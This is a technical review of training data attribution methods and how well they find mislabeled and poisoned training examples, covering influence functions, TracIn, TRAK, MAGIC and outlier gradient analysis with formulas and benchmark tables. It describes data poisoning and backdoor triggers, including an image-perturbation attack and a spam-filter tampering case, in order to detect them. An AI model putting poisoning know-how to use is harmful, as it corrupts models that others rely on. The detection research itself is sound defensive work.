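# Benchmarking training data attribution methods for finding mislabeled and poisoned examples

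## How attribution scores are used to look for bad training data

Training data attribution methods trace a machine-learning model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. Each method takes one behaviour of a trained model, such as labelling a particular photograph "dog", and scores every training example by how much it contributed. The idea comes from statistics, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s studied how much a single data point could change a fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Researchers have since used the scores to explain predictions, select training data and find examples that should not be in the dataset.

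A mislabeled example is a training example with a wrong label, usually by accident, as when an annotator or a faulty script marks a cat as a dog. A poisoned example is one that somebody planted to make the model misbehave on chosen inputs. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes a company that tampers with a spam filter's training data so that the filter blocks a competitor's email. Some poisoned examples create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger.

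Poisoned examples may be mislabeled, but they can also look normal. Koh and Liang kept the labels and changed training images too slightly for people to notice. They attacked a dog-versus-fish classifier with 1,800 training images, targeting each test image separately, and flipped the prediction on 335 of 591 test images by changing just one training image per attack. Poisoned examples also usually share a target, while accidental errors tend to be unrelated. This matters for any method that scores examples one at a time because, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note, the combined effect of related examples on a prediction can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

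### From retraining to gradients

The most direct way to measure an example's contribution is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Doing this for every example in a training set of *n* examples takes *n* + 1 training runs. Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same data can differ enough to hide the effect of removing one example. Most practical methods therefore estimate the effect from an already trained model.

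A model's *p* adjustable numbers, its parameters, form a vector $\theta$. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$, and training lowers the average loss over the training examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$. The gradient $g_i=\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta)$ describes how the loss on $z_i$ changes with each parameter. Training on $z_i$ moves the parameters in the opposite direction to $g_i$, and the gradient's length helps determine how far they move. The query $q$ is an input paired with an output, for which one wants to trace the model's behaviour, and $g_q$ is its gradient.

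The influence function estimates what removing or reweighting an example would do to the loss on the query:

$$\text{IF}(z_i,q)=g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i,\qquad H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta^2 L(z_j,\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, a *p* × *p* table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. $H^{-1}$ is its inverse, and $\top$ turns a column into a row so that the product is a single number. Divided by *n*, the score estimates how much the query's loss would rise if $z_i$ were removed from the training data, so a positive score marks an example that helped to lower the loss. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because they start from the effect of adding weight to an example. They describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the resistance of the other training data, so an example counts for more if its gradient points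 in a direction where the other examples constrain the parameters only weakly.

The behaviour measure, the number that stands for the query's behaviour, can be something other than loss. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines attribution for any number computed from the model and the query, such as the score of one answer or a margin between answers. The gradient of that number then replaces $g_q$. If the measure increases as the behaviour gets stronger, the signs reverse.

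The influence function is hard to compute for large models because it requires the inverse Hessian. With $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters, computing the inverse directly takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations, and storing it takes $p^2$ numbers. *dattri*, a software library and benchmark for attribution methods (Deng, Li et al., 2024), includes tests on an image classifier with 4.83 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Its Hessian would have about 23 trillion entries, or about 93 terabytes at four bytes each.

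Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix. One shortcut they use, now known as LiSSA, computes only the product $H^{-1}g_q$, by repeating a cheap update:

$$r_0=g_q,\qquad r_j=g_q+(I-\tilde H_j)\,r_{j-1}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $\tilde H_j$ is the Hessian on a small random sample of the training data. If the loss is suitably scaled, $r_j$ approaches $H^{-1}g_q$ over successive rounds. Multiplying $\tilde H_j$ by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require writing out the matrix. Scoring each training example then takes only a dot product between the result and that example's gradient. LiSSA is still slow. It usually needs thousands of rounds, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025).

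Another weakness is that the derivation assumes training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of deep networks. In practice, people add a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it invertible, but Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that this constant is hard to choose when there is no true answer to compare with.

A simpler family of scores does without the Hessian. Suppose training takes one step on $z_i$. The parameters move by $-\eta g_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. To a first approximation the loss on the query then changes by $-\eta\, g_q\cdot g_i$. If the dot product is positive, the step on $z_i$ lowered the query's loss as well. Grad-Dot uses this product as the score, and Grad-Cos divides it by the lengths of both gradients, written $\lVert g\rVert$, which leaves the cosine of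 the angle between them:

$$\text{Grad-Dot}(z_i,q)=g_q\cdot g_i,\qquad \text{Grad-Cos}(z_i,q)=\frac{g_q\cdot g_i}{\lVert g_q\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert}.$$

Both normally use only the finished model. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, wanted to credit an example with what it did throughout training. Their ideal score adds up the actual drops in the query's loss at every step that used the example, but computing it would mean replaying the whole run. TracIn, in its practical form, uses *K* checkpoints instead, copies of the parameters saved along the way:

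$$\text{TracIn}(z_i,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\; g_q^{(k)}\cdot g_i^{(k)}.$$

The superscript $(k)$ means that the gradient comes from checkpoint *k*, and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate in that stretch of training. On a small network for handwritten digits, the dot-product approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the real changes in loss. Losses flatten and gradients shrink late in training, and a single checkpoint from the middle of the run agreed better with step-by-step scores than the last one did. Pruthi and colleagues also see an advantage for their method over leave-one-out reasoning when a dataset contains near copies, because deleting one copy may change nothing even though the copies together matter a good deal.

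TRAK (Park and colleagues) shrinks each gradient by random projection, then applies a formula from logistic regression, a simple classifier for which attribution is well understood. It usually averages the results over several trained models to reduce variation due to chance.

### Searching without a query and with one

Someone who suspects errors in a dataset but has not seen the model do anything wrong has no query to start from. The usual substitute is self-influence, an example's attribution score with itself as the query. One computes it for every training example and ranks the examples from highest to lowest. Mislabeled examples should rank high. If a cat is labeled "dog", little else in the data supports that label, so the model fits it mainly by learning that one example, and removing the example should sharply raise the loss on the wrong label. Removing an ordinary dog changes little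 because thousands of other examples support its label. Koh and Liang propose using the ranking to decide which examples human reviewers should read first. Reviewers are still needed because a rare example with a correct label may also have little support elsewhere in the data.

Under Grad-Dot, an example's self-influence is the squared length of its gradient. Under Grad-Cos, self-influence is useless because the angle between a gradient and itself is zero, so every example scores 1, as Deng and colleagues observe. With the influence function, self-influence is again slow to compute, because each example becomes its own query and LiSSA would have to run *n* times.

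A search with a query starts from a known misbehaviour and traces it to its sources in the training data. Koh and Liang demonstrate this with a model trained on the hospital records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the training data, 3 had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, leaving 3 returns among 4 children, and the retrained model misclassified many children in the test set. They used one of these misclassified children as the query. The 4 children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential on that prediction as the next most influential patients. Inspecting the model's weights would not have revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 patient features had larger weights than the feature that marked a child.

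Which end of the ranking to check for bad examples depends on the output used in the query. Koh and Liang paired the child with the correct outcome, so the 3 children in the training data who had returned to hospital got strongly negative scores. If they had paired the same child with the model's wrong answer, examples that pushed the model towards that answer would have got positive scores.

An example with two parameters shows how much the choice of score and search can matter. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), and training examples A and B have gradients (0.1, 0) and (3, 10).

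| Training example | Gradient | Grad-Dot with the query | Grad-Cos with the query | Grad-Dot self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | (3, 10) | 3 | about 0.29 | 109 |

B's dot product with the query is 1 × 3 + 0 × 10 = 3. Dividing this by the length of B's gradient, √109 or about 10.4, gives about 0.29. B's self-influence is 3² + 10² = 109.

### Scoring a detector

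Every search produces a ranking of the training examples. Researchers can grade this ranking if they know which examples are bad, usually because they planted them. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random bad example ranks above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers call it AUC.

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, and recall is the share of bad examples that the search has flagged. Precision among the top-ranked examples is the easiest measure to interpret. If a reviewer reads the first 100 examples and finds that 40 are bad, precision is 0.4. Pruthi and colleagues plot recall against the fraction of the dataset inspected. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking has an expected AUPRC roughly equal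 to the share of bad examples in the data, so a score of 0.1 is no better than chance if a tenth of the data is bad, but much better than chance if one example in a thousand is.

AUROC, by contrast, does not depend on how common the bad examples are, which can make it misleading. For example, two datasets might each have 100,000 examples, with 10,000 bad ones in the first and 100 in the second. In both, a detector ranks all the bad examples directly below the highest-ranked 1% of the good ones.

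| Bad examples | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC from guessing | Precision at the top* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0 |

*Among as many top-ranked examples as there are bad ones in the dataset.

The AUROC is the same in both cases because each bad example outranks 99% of the good ones. But in the second dataset the remaining 1% is 999 good examples, about ten times the number of bad ones, and they rank above all the bad ones. A reviewer who checked the top 100 examples would find no bad ones, and would have to check about 1,100 to find them all. Poisoned examples are often this rare, so AUROC alone is a poor guide to whether a reviewer would find them.

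Researchers test attribution methods in several ways, including how well they detect bad data. Sanity tests, such as those in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020), check minimal requirements, for instance that the ranking changes when a randomly initialised model replaces the trained one. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method predicts retraining results. It is the rank correlation between summed attribution scores and the real outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. In label-recovery tests, researchers change some labels on purpose and measure how near the top of the ranking those examples land. In poison-recovery tests, they plant examples that cause a particular misbehaviour and measure how well the scores separate those examples from the rest.

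## Tests that need no planted errors: sanity tests and predicting retraining

Sanity tests and retraining tests need no planted errors, so researchers can run them on any dataset. Both are common ways to compare attribution methods, though neither directly measures how well a method finds bad data.

### Three sanity tests

Hanawa and colleagues set three minimal requirements. Their model randomization test ranks the training examples for the same query twice, once with the trained model and once with a randomly initialised one. The rank correlation should be close to zero, since a ranking that stays the same cannot reflect what the model learned. The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked training example has the class that the model predicted for the query. The identical subclass test randomly merges each dataset's classes into two new ones and trains a model on those. The top-ranked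 example must then come from the query's original class, so a frog does not count as a match for a cat even if both are in the same merged class.

They used two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with logistic regression and neural networks as models. For each test they trained a model on part of the data, drew 500 test inputs as queries, and repeated the procedure ten times. All the gradient-based methods passed the randomization test, while measures that compare only the raw inputs failed, as they must. The class tests separated the gradient methods much more sharply:

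| Method | Identical class, average success rate | Identical subclass, average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Relative influence is a version of the influence function that cancels the lengths of the gradients, as Grad-Cos does for Grad-Dot. In both pairs, the version without lengths did better, which fits Hanawa and colleagues' diagnosis. A dot product depends on length as well as direction, so a training example with a very long gradient can outrank the others even if its direction is only slightly similar to the query's. This is why B beat A under Grad-Dot in the earlier example with two parameters. If the query's gradient were (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), B would still come first, with a score of 10 to A's 0. The same thing happened with an image classifier,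 where Grad-Dot and the influence function repeatedly selected the very few training images with extremely long gradients, whatever the class of the query.

Grad-Cos also has a built-in tendency to pick the same class. In logistic regression, an example's gradient combines its input $x$ with its residual $r$, which is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 at the example's label and 0 everywhere else. The cosine then splits into two factors:

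$$\text{Grad-Cos}(z,z')=\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x').$$

A residual is negative or zero at the label and positive or zero elsewhere. The residuals of two examples with the same label therefore never have opposite signs in any entry, so $\cos(r,r')$ cannot be negative. For instance, (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3) are residuals of class 1 examples, and their dot product is 0.17. The dot product can be negative when the labels differ. It is −0.11 for the first of these residuals and (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), which comes from a class 2 example.

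A model can pass the identical class test without having learned anything. A logistic regression whose weights are all zero gives each of the *C* classes the same probability. The residuals of two examples then have a cosine of 1 if the labels match and −1/(*C* − 1) if they differ. Pixel brightnesses are never negative, so $\cos(x,x')$ is never negative for images, and Grad-Cos will rank an example with the query's label first.

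Hanawa and colleagues evaluated explanations for users, who may stop trusting a classifier that justifies "cat" by showing them a dog. Finding bad data requires telling mislabeled examples from correct ones, which the identical class test does not measure. It counts a photograph of a cat labeled "dog" as a dog, so a method gets the same credit for ranking that photograph first as for ranking a real dog first. The long gradients that hurt Grad-Dot on this test may even help it in a search without a query, where it ranks examples by gradient length.

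The randomization test is also weaker than it looks. A ranking that passes it depends on the model's parameters, but training may not have made the ranking any better. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed scores from randomly initialised models. TRAK, the influence function and TracIn all gave an LDS above 0, and an AUROC above 0.5 for finding flipped labels in a set of 1,000 examples, a tenth of them mislabeled. TRAK did best, and its results improved as it averaged over more untrained models. With the language model GPT-2, scores from the model before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.182, slightly better than the 0.161 from the fine-tuned model whose behaviour they were meant to predict. An untrained model's gradients still carry information about inputs and labels.

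### Stability across training runs

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, object to the identical class test because an example of another class can be truly influential by supplying a contrast. A model learning to recognise strings that contain the letter *a* also needs strings without it, and those may affect its prediction on a string that has one just as much.

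Their other complaint is that retraining the same model changes the scores. They trained small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 images from MNIST, and varied the random starting parameters, the data order and the batch size one at a time. For each of 200 test images, they correlated the scores from pairs of models. As a remedy, they tried averaging the scores over 20 models with different starting parameters and data orders, and compared the result with the average over 20 other models.

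| Method | Correlation between initializations | Correlation between data orders | Correlation between two averages of 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.043 | 0.112 | 0.595 |
| Influence function | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.005 |
| TracIn | 0.782 | 0.849 | 0.939 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.782 | 0.933 | 0.960 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.955 | 0.976 | 0.996 |

Averaging made most methods more stable, but not the influence function, even though K and Søgaard inverted the Hessian exactly. The instability of leave-one-out retraining is a bigger problem, because the influence function estimates its result and researchers often treat that result as the correct answer. If removing one image has almost unrelated effects in two runs, a method cannot predict both. On a second dataset, of handwritten letters, the correlation for leave-one-out retraining was only 0.007 even after averaging.

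A stable method need not be accurate. Ranking examples by raw pixel similarity would give a correlation of 1 between any two models, because it doesn't use the models at all. A high correlation over the whole dataset can also hide disagreement about the highest-ranked examples, which matter most. For the handwritten letters, Grad-Cos had a correlation of 0.963 between initializations, but the top tenths of its rankings overlapped by only 35%. Someone checking examples from the top down would mostly see different ones depending on the initialization. K and Søgaard recommended detection of planted backdoor examples as a better test.

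### How the linear datamodeling score works

LDS tests whether the scores predict what happens when many examples are missing at once. For a query $q$ and a method that gives each training example $z_i$ a score $\tau(z_i,q)$, the procedure is:

1. Draw *m* random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, all the same size, often half of it.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output on the query, $f_{S_j}(q)$.
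3. Add up the scores of the examples in each subset to get a prediction for that subset.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between the predictions and the recorded outputs.

$$\text{LDS}(q)=\rho\Big(\big\{f_{S_j}(q)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\tau(z_i,q)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Researchers then average the result over many queries. A value of 1 means the scores rank the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means the ranking is no better than chance.

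Suppose four training examples have scores A = 4, B = 2, C = 1 and D = −3, and the recorded output is the probability of the query's answer.

| Subset | Predicted sum | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 1 | 0.90 | 2 |
| A, C | 5 | 2 | 0.95 | 1 |
| B, D | −1 | 3 | 0.40 | 3 |
| C, D | −2 | 4 | 0.30 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 1 for two of the subsets, so the squared differences add up to 2. With four subsets, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8.

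The LDS depends only on the order of the sums. Adding 10 to every score would add 20 to every sum and leave the LDS unchanged, so a high LDS does not show that a method puts the cutoff between helpful and harmful examples in the right place.

### LDS results so far

In their 2024 benchmark, Deng and colleagues used 50 models trained on random halves of the data. On logistic regression, every method beat chance, and most versions of the influence function did better than the other families. Most methods did much worse on a small neural network. On a larger image classifier, a music model and a small language model, only the version of TRAK averaged over several models clearly beat chance, and the influence functions ran out of time or memory. Zhang and colleagues later measured TRAK in similar settings and got an LDS of about 0.32 for the image classifier and 0.46 for the music model.

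Much higher values are now possible. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training example a weight and compute exactly how the query's loss at the end of training would respond to a small change in each weight. They do this by differentiating backwards through every training step, so they don't have to assume that training reached the lowest point of the loss. When they removed random sets of 1% of the data, the LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on the language model. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, got much the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and checked four methods against 400 retrained models:

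| Method | How it works | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Splits the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function with an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC gets these values partly because Ilyas and Engstrom make the task easier by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the retrained models differ only in what was removed. The scores then describe one training run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found that such scores can be useless for another run. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic and scored blocks of 512 tokens. Over stretches of 100 training steps, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99, while a gradient dot product from a single checkpoint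 was close to 0 on the same retraining data. But when they changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings of the same blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09. Patterns across whole types of data did carry over. In every run, for example, worked arithmetic examples were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

This matters for data cleaning because people usually clean a dataset to train a new model on it. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging MAGIC over seeds when average behaviour matters, the same remedy as K and Søgaard's. Long runs are another obstacle. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, Lee and colleagues' calculation overflowed and left 45% of the blocks without a finite score. After they limited the size of the intermediate values, every block had a score, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, which they could not distinguish from chance with 12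 subsets per seed.

### Why LDS values are hard to compare

When researchers do not fix the seed, randomness in retraining pulls LDS towards zero even if the scores are perfect. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out by how much. Let $\lambda$ be the variance due to retraining noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and let *R* be the number of models trained on each subset. Then, for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation,

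$$\text{measured correlation}=\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the median $\lambda$ was 3.43, so a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one model per subset and about 0.77 with five. For a language model on Wikipedia text, the median was 0.39, so a perfect method would score about 0.85 with one model per subset. An LDS of 0.3 can therefore mean different things in different papers. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two models per subset and correct for it.

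A method's LDS also depends on its settings. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tripled the LDS of one version of the influence function by raising the constant added to the Hessian's diagonal from 0.0001 to 0.01. The best settings differed between datasets and models. For example, scores from the fifth pass through the training data were best for a digit classifier but did poorly for a classifier of cats and dogs. Comparing settings by LDS requires retrained models, which someone cleaning a single dataset is unlikely to have. Wang and colleagues offer a rule for choosing the diagonal constant that needs only the trained model, and in many of their experiments it came close to the best value.

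The sum in step 3 gives each example a fixed contribution, whatever else is in the training data, so it cannot describe near copies whose removal matters only when all of them are removed. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, built a reasoning task with 24 groups of training data, some interchangeable and some useful only together. They fitted an additive model directly to the results of retraining, which avoids any error from gradients. Doubling the number of subsets from 512 to 1,024 only reduced its normalised error from 0.687 to 0.669. A model that allowed for interactions reached 0.071. It also halved the error in predicting what happens when all the groups that teach one step are removed together.

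### Why LDS reveals little about rare poison

Removing all the poisoned examples at once is what matters with a backdoor. Suppose 50 of 5,000 training examples are poisoned. A random half of the data contains 25 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Among 50 random halves, the number would typically range from about 17 to 33. The chance that a random half contains none is less than one in 10¹⁵, so in practice none of the subsets would show what the model does without the poison. Removing a random 1% of the data is no better, since it removes only 0.5 of the 50 poisoned examples on average.

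If 17 poisoned examples are enough to create the backdoor, almost every retrained model will have it. Outputs on a query with the trigger will then barely depend on the poison, and LDS will mostly reflect other differences between the subsets. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) makes a similar point about image generators: a reduced training set may still contain enough examples of a concept to preserve it, so the output hardly changes until their number falls below some threshold.

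LDS can miss the poison even if there is no threshold and contributions simply add up. Suppose the true contributions of the 4,950 clean examples are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each poisoned example contributes 3. In the sums over random halves, the clean examples account for about 92% of the variance and the poisoned ones for 8%. Two imaginary methods show what this does to LDS, ignoring retraining noise:

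| Scores | LDS | AUROC for finding the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for every clean example, 0 for every poisoned one | about 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 0 for every clean example, 1 for every poisoned one | about 0.28 | 1 |

The method that finds no poison beats the perfect detector by a wide margin. Real methods are less extreme, and some evidence suggests that those with higher LDS also tend to choose better top-ranked examples. *LoRIF* (2026) compares LDS with a score based only on the top-ranked examples and reports close agreement across all but one of the methods it covers. But that comparison concerns examples that influence ordinary queries, not a small group planted for one purpose.

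A more direct check is to remove the top-ranked data all at once, retrain, and compare the result with removing the same amount at random. Quirke and colleagues did this with a language model they had fine-tuned on biosecurity material. Leaving out the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most influential raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The same comparison would show whether a suspected backdoor's trigger stops working once the top-ranked examples are removed.

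## Finding wrong labels: self-influence, outlier gradients and trusted examples

In the standard label-recovery test, researchers change some of the training labels, rank the examples by self-influence, and count how many of the changed labels a reviewer would find by working down the ranking. Koh and Liang ran the test on a spam filter. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, trained a logistic regression on the words in the emails, and simulated a reviewer who corrected each flipped label they reached. Over 40 repeats with different flips, self-influence found the wrong labels faster than ranking the emails by loss, and both beat checking at random.

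Pruthi and colleagues used more realistic errors. They trained a model on correct labels, then relabeled 10% of the images with the incorrect class that the model scored highest, so a cat was more likely to become a dog than a truck. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, TracIn placed more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of its ranking. The influence function and one other attribution method each placed less than 50% there. A reviewer using TracIn would check 10,000 images to find a little over 4,000 errors, a precision of about 0.4.

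### Why plain loss is hard to beat

Wrong labels tend to have high loss because the rest of the data teaches the model to expect another label. They tend to have long gradients for the same reason. In a logistic regression with two classes, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to an example's own label, and $x$ its input. The loss is $-\log p$, and the two kinds of self-influence are

$$\text{Grad-Dot: } (1-p)^2\,\lVert x\rVert^2,\qquad \text{influence function: } (1-p)^2\; x^\top H^{-1}x.$$

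If the model assigns an email's label a probability of 5%, the loss is 3.0 and $1-p$ is 0.95. At 95%, both are about 0.05. Ranking examples by $1-p$ gives the same order as ranking them by loss, so a self-influence ranking can differ from a loss ranking only because of the other factor, which does not depend on the label. For Grad-Dot, that factor is the squared length of the input, which is larger for emails with many words. For the influence function, it measures how unusual the email is compared with the rest of the data.

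Accounting for how unusual an example is can help find wrong labels, because an unusual example has few similar ones to offset its effect on the model. If its label is wrong, the model can fit that label anyway, leaving only a modest loss. The influence function corrects for this by raising the example's score, which may explain Koh and Liang's result. This correction also raises the scores of rare emails with correct labels.

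Deep networks make the problem harder because they can memorise wrong labels. Pruthi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had a training accuracy of 99.6%, so it disagreed with the given label on only about 200 images and must have learned at least 4,800 of the 5,000 wrong labels. In a model like this, loss and gradient length can be small for right and wrong labels alike. TracIn partly avoids this by including checkpoints from before the model has memorised everything. The checkpoint from epoch 30 (the 30th pass through the data) revealed more mislabeled deer and frogs, and the one from epoch 150 revealed more mislabeled trucks. But one could also average the loss over the same checkpoints, and Pruthi and colleagues did not compare TracIn with any ranking by loss. Their result therefore does not show how much of TracIn's success comes from using gradients and how much from using earlier checkpoints.

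Deng and colleagues' benchmark compared more methods, again without a loss ranking. On MNIST digits, most methods beat chance with both logistic regression and a small neural network, and some had an AUROC close to 1. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, a larger image classifier, every method did much worse, and only TRAK's AUROC stayed above 0.5. Grad-Cos, which had come first in Hanawa and colleagues' class tests, failed throughout because its self-influence is the same for every example.

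These results are probably optimistic, since Deng and colleagues report each method at its best over a range of settings, and someone with a real dataset doesn't know which setting finds the most errors. The CIFAR-10 result also seems hard to reconcile with TracIn's success on similar images. One difference is that Deng and colleagues used 5,000 training images instead of 50,000. With fewer similar images to support each correct label, the wrong ones may stand out less.

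### Outlier gradient analysis

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, propose to drop the Hessian and look for training examples whose gradients are unusual. Their argument starts from the influence function, with the total loss on a reference set as the behaviour measure. Written with the same sign as before, the score of training example $z_i$ is

$$s_i=v\cdot g_i,\qquad v=H^{-1}\sum_{q} g_q .$$

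The sum runs over the reference set, and a negative $s_i$ marks a harmful example. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. The vector $v$ is the same for every training example, so only $g_i$ can make one example helpful and another harmful.
2. In a trained model most examples help, and the harmful ones are a small minority.
3. Harmful examples should therefore be outliers among the gradients, and a suitable outlier detector should find them without $v$ or the Hessian.

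Chhabra and colleagues call the third step a hypothesis, and it does not follow from the other two. Whether an example is harmful depends on which side of a plane its gradient lies, and $v$ determines the plane. Suppose $v=(1,0)$ and most gradients are short. An example with gradient (5, 0) is an outlier but very helpful, one with gradient (0, 5) is an outlier with no effect, and one with gradient (−0.5, 0) is harmful but not an outlier.

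One argument partly supports the hypothesis. If training has fully converged and the loss has no extra penalty terms, the training gradients add up to zero, and so do the scores. If only 10% of the examples are harmful, their scores must then be nine times as large on average as those of the helpful ones, so their gradients must extend further in the direction opposite to $v$. But an outlier detector does not have access to that direction. The argument also fails when the training set itself is the reference set, as in most of Chhabra and colleagues' experiments, because $v$ and all the scores are then zero.

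They try three detectors. An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly at random values of randomly chosen coordinates, and flags the gradients that end up alone after few splits. The L1 version adds up the absolute values of each gradient's entries and flags the gradients with the largest totals. The L2 version flags the longest gradients. Grad-Dot self-influence is the square of this length, so it ranks examples in exactly the same order.

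The L1 version is close to a ranking by loss. Chhabra and colleagues mostly use the gradients of the network's last layer, which multiply each entry of the residual by each entry of $h$, the list of features that the layer receives. The residual is $-(1-p)$ at the example's label, and its other entries add up to $1-p$. The L1 score is therefore

$$2\,(1-p)\,\lVert h\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. Without that factor, it would rank examples exactly by loss.

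### The evidence for outlier gradients

Chhabra and colleagues first test the method on 250 artificial points arranged in two interlocking half-moons, with the labels of 20 points flipped. They score each detector by the share of points it correctly classifies as mislabeled or not.

| Method | Detection accuracy | Test accuracy after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 92% | 90% |
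| Confidence in the given label | 82% | 89% |
| Influence function, exact Hessian | 90% | 90% |
| Isolation forest | 96% | 96% |
| L1 or L2 | 98% | 87% |

Seven of the nine comparison methods score 82%, which is worse than flagging nothing. A detector that flags 25 points scores 82% if none is mislabeled and 98% if they include all 20 errors. A confidence score would be unlikely to miss every error while the closely related L1 score catches every one, so the gap may reflect how the comparison methods were set up.

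The last column is also puzzling, because removing nearly all the errors and few other points should not make a classifier worse. But the test set has only 100 points, so the drop from 90% to 87% is a difference of three test points and could be chance. Even the isolation forest's gain is only six test points.

The stronger evidence comes from CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from paid online annotators, whose mistakes are more realistic than random flips. Three people labeled each image. Depending on which of their labels one uses, 9%, 17% or 40% are wrong. Chhabra and colleagues trimmed 5% of the training images with each version of their method, retrained the network and measured its accuracy on correctly labeled test images:

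| Method | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trimming | 90.87 | 89.17 | 82.27 |
| Confidence in the given label | 91.38 | 90.09 | 83.65 |
| TRAK | 91.73 | 90.07 | 83.52 |
| Self-influence, using LiSSA | 92.07 | 89.58 | 83.01 |
| Isolation forest | 91.36 | 90.20 | 83.72 |
| L1 | 91.86 | 90.66 | 84.20 |
| L2 | 92.21 | 90.25 | 82.99 |

The confidence method ranks images by the probability the model gives their label, which produces the same order as ranking by loss. At 40% noise it beats TRAK, LiSSA self-influence, the L2 version and every other influence method in the comparison except the L1 version and the isolation forest. The L1 version leads by 0.55 points, which is probably a real difference because the standard deviation over five runs is about 0.2 for each. If both trimmed the same number of images, the improvement comes from the extra factor $\lVert h\rVert_1$.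 The isolation forest's lead of 0.07 points is too small to be meaningful.

No version is best in every test. L2 is best at 9% noise but falls behind confidence at 40%. On CIFAR-100N, a similar dataset with 100 classes and 40% wrong labels, L2 raises accuracy from 57.36% to 61.40%, while confidence reaches 60.51% and L1 reaches 60.32%. Someone who had to choose a version in advance could easily get lower accuracy than the best figures.

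The amount trimmed also matters. With 40% of the labels wrong, trimming 5% of the images removes at most an eighth of the errors, so even a perfect detector would leave the dataset very noisy. When Chhabra and colleagues varied the share trimmed from 2.5% to 12.5% at this noise level, accuracy with L1 stayed between 84.12% and 84.32%, while accuracy with L2 ranged from 82.99% to 84.48%. The best result was 84.51%, from the ordinary influence function with LiSSA and a 2.5% trim. They chose 5% after comparing test accuracies, which requires a test set with clean labels.

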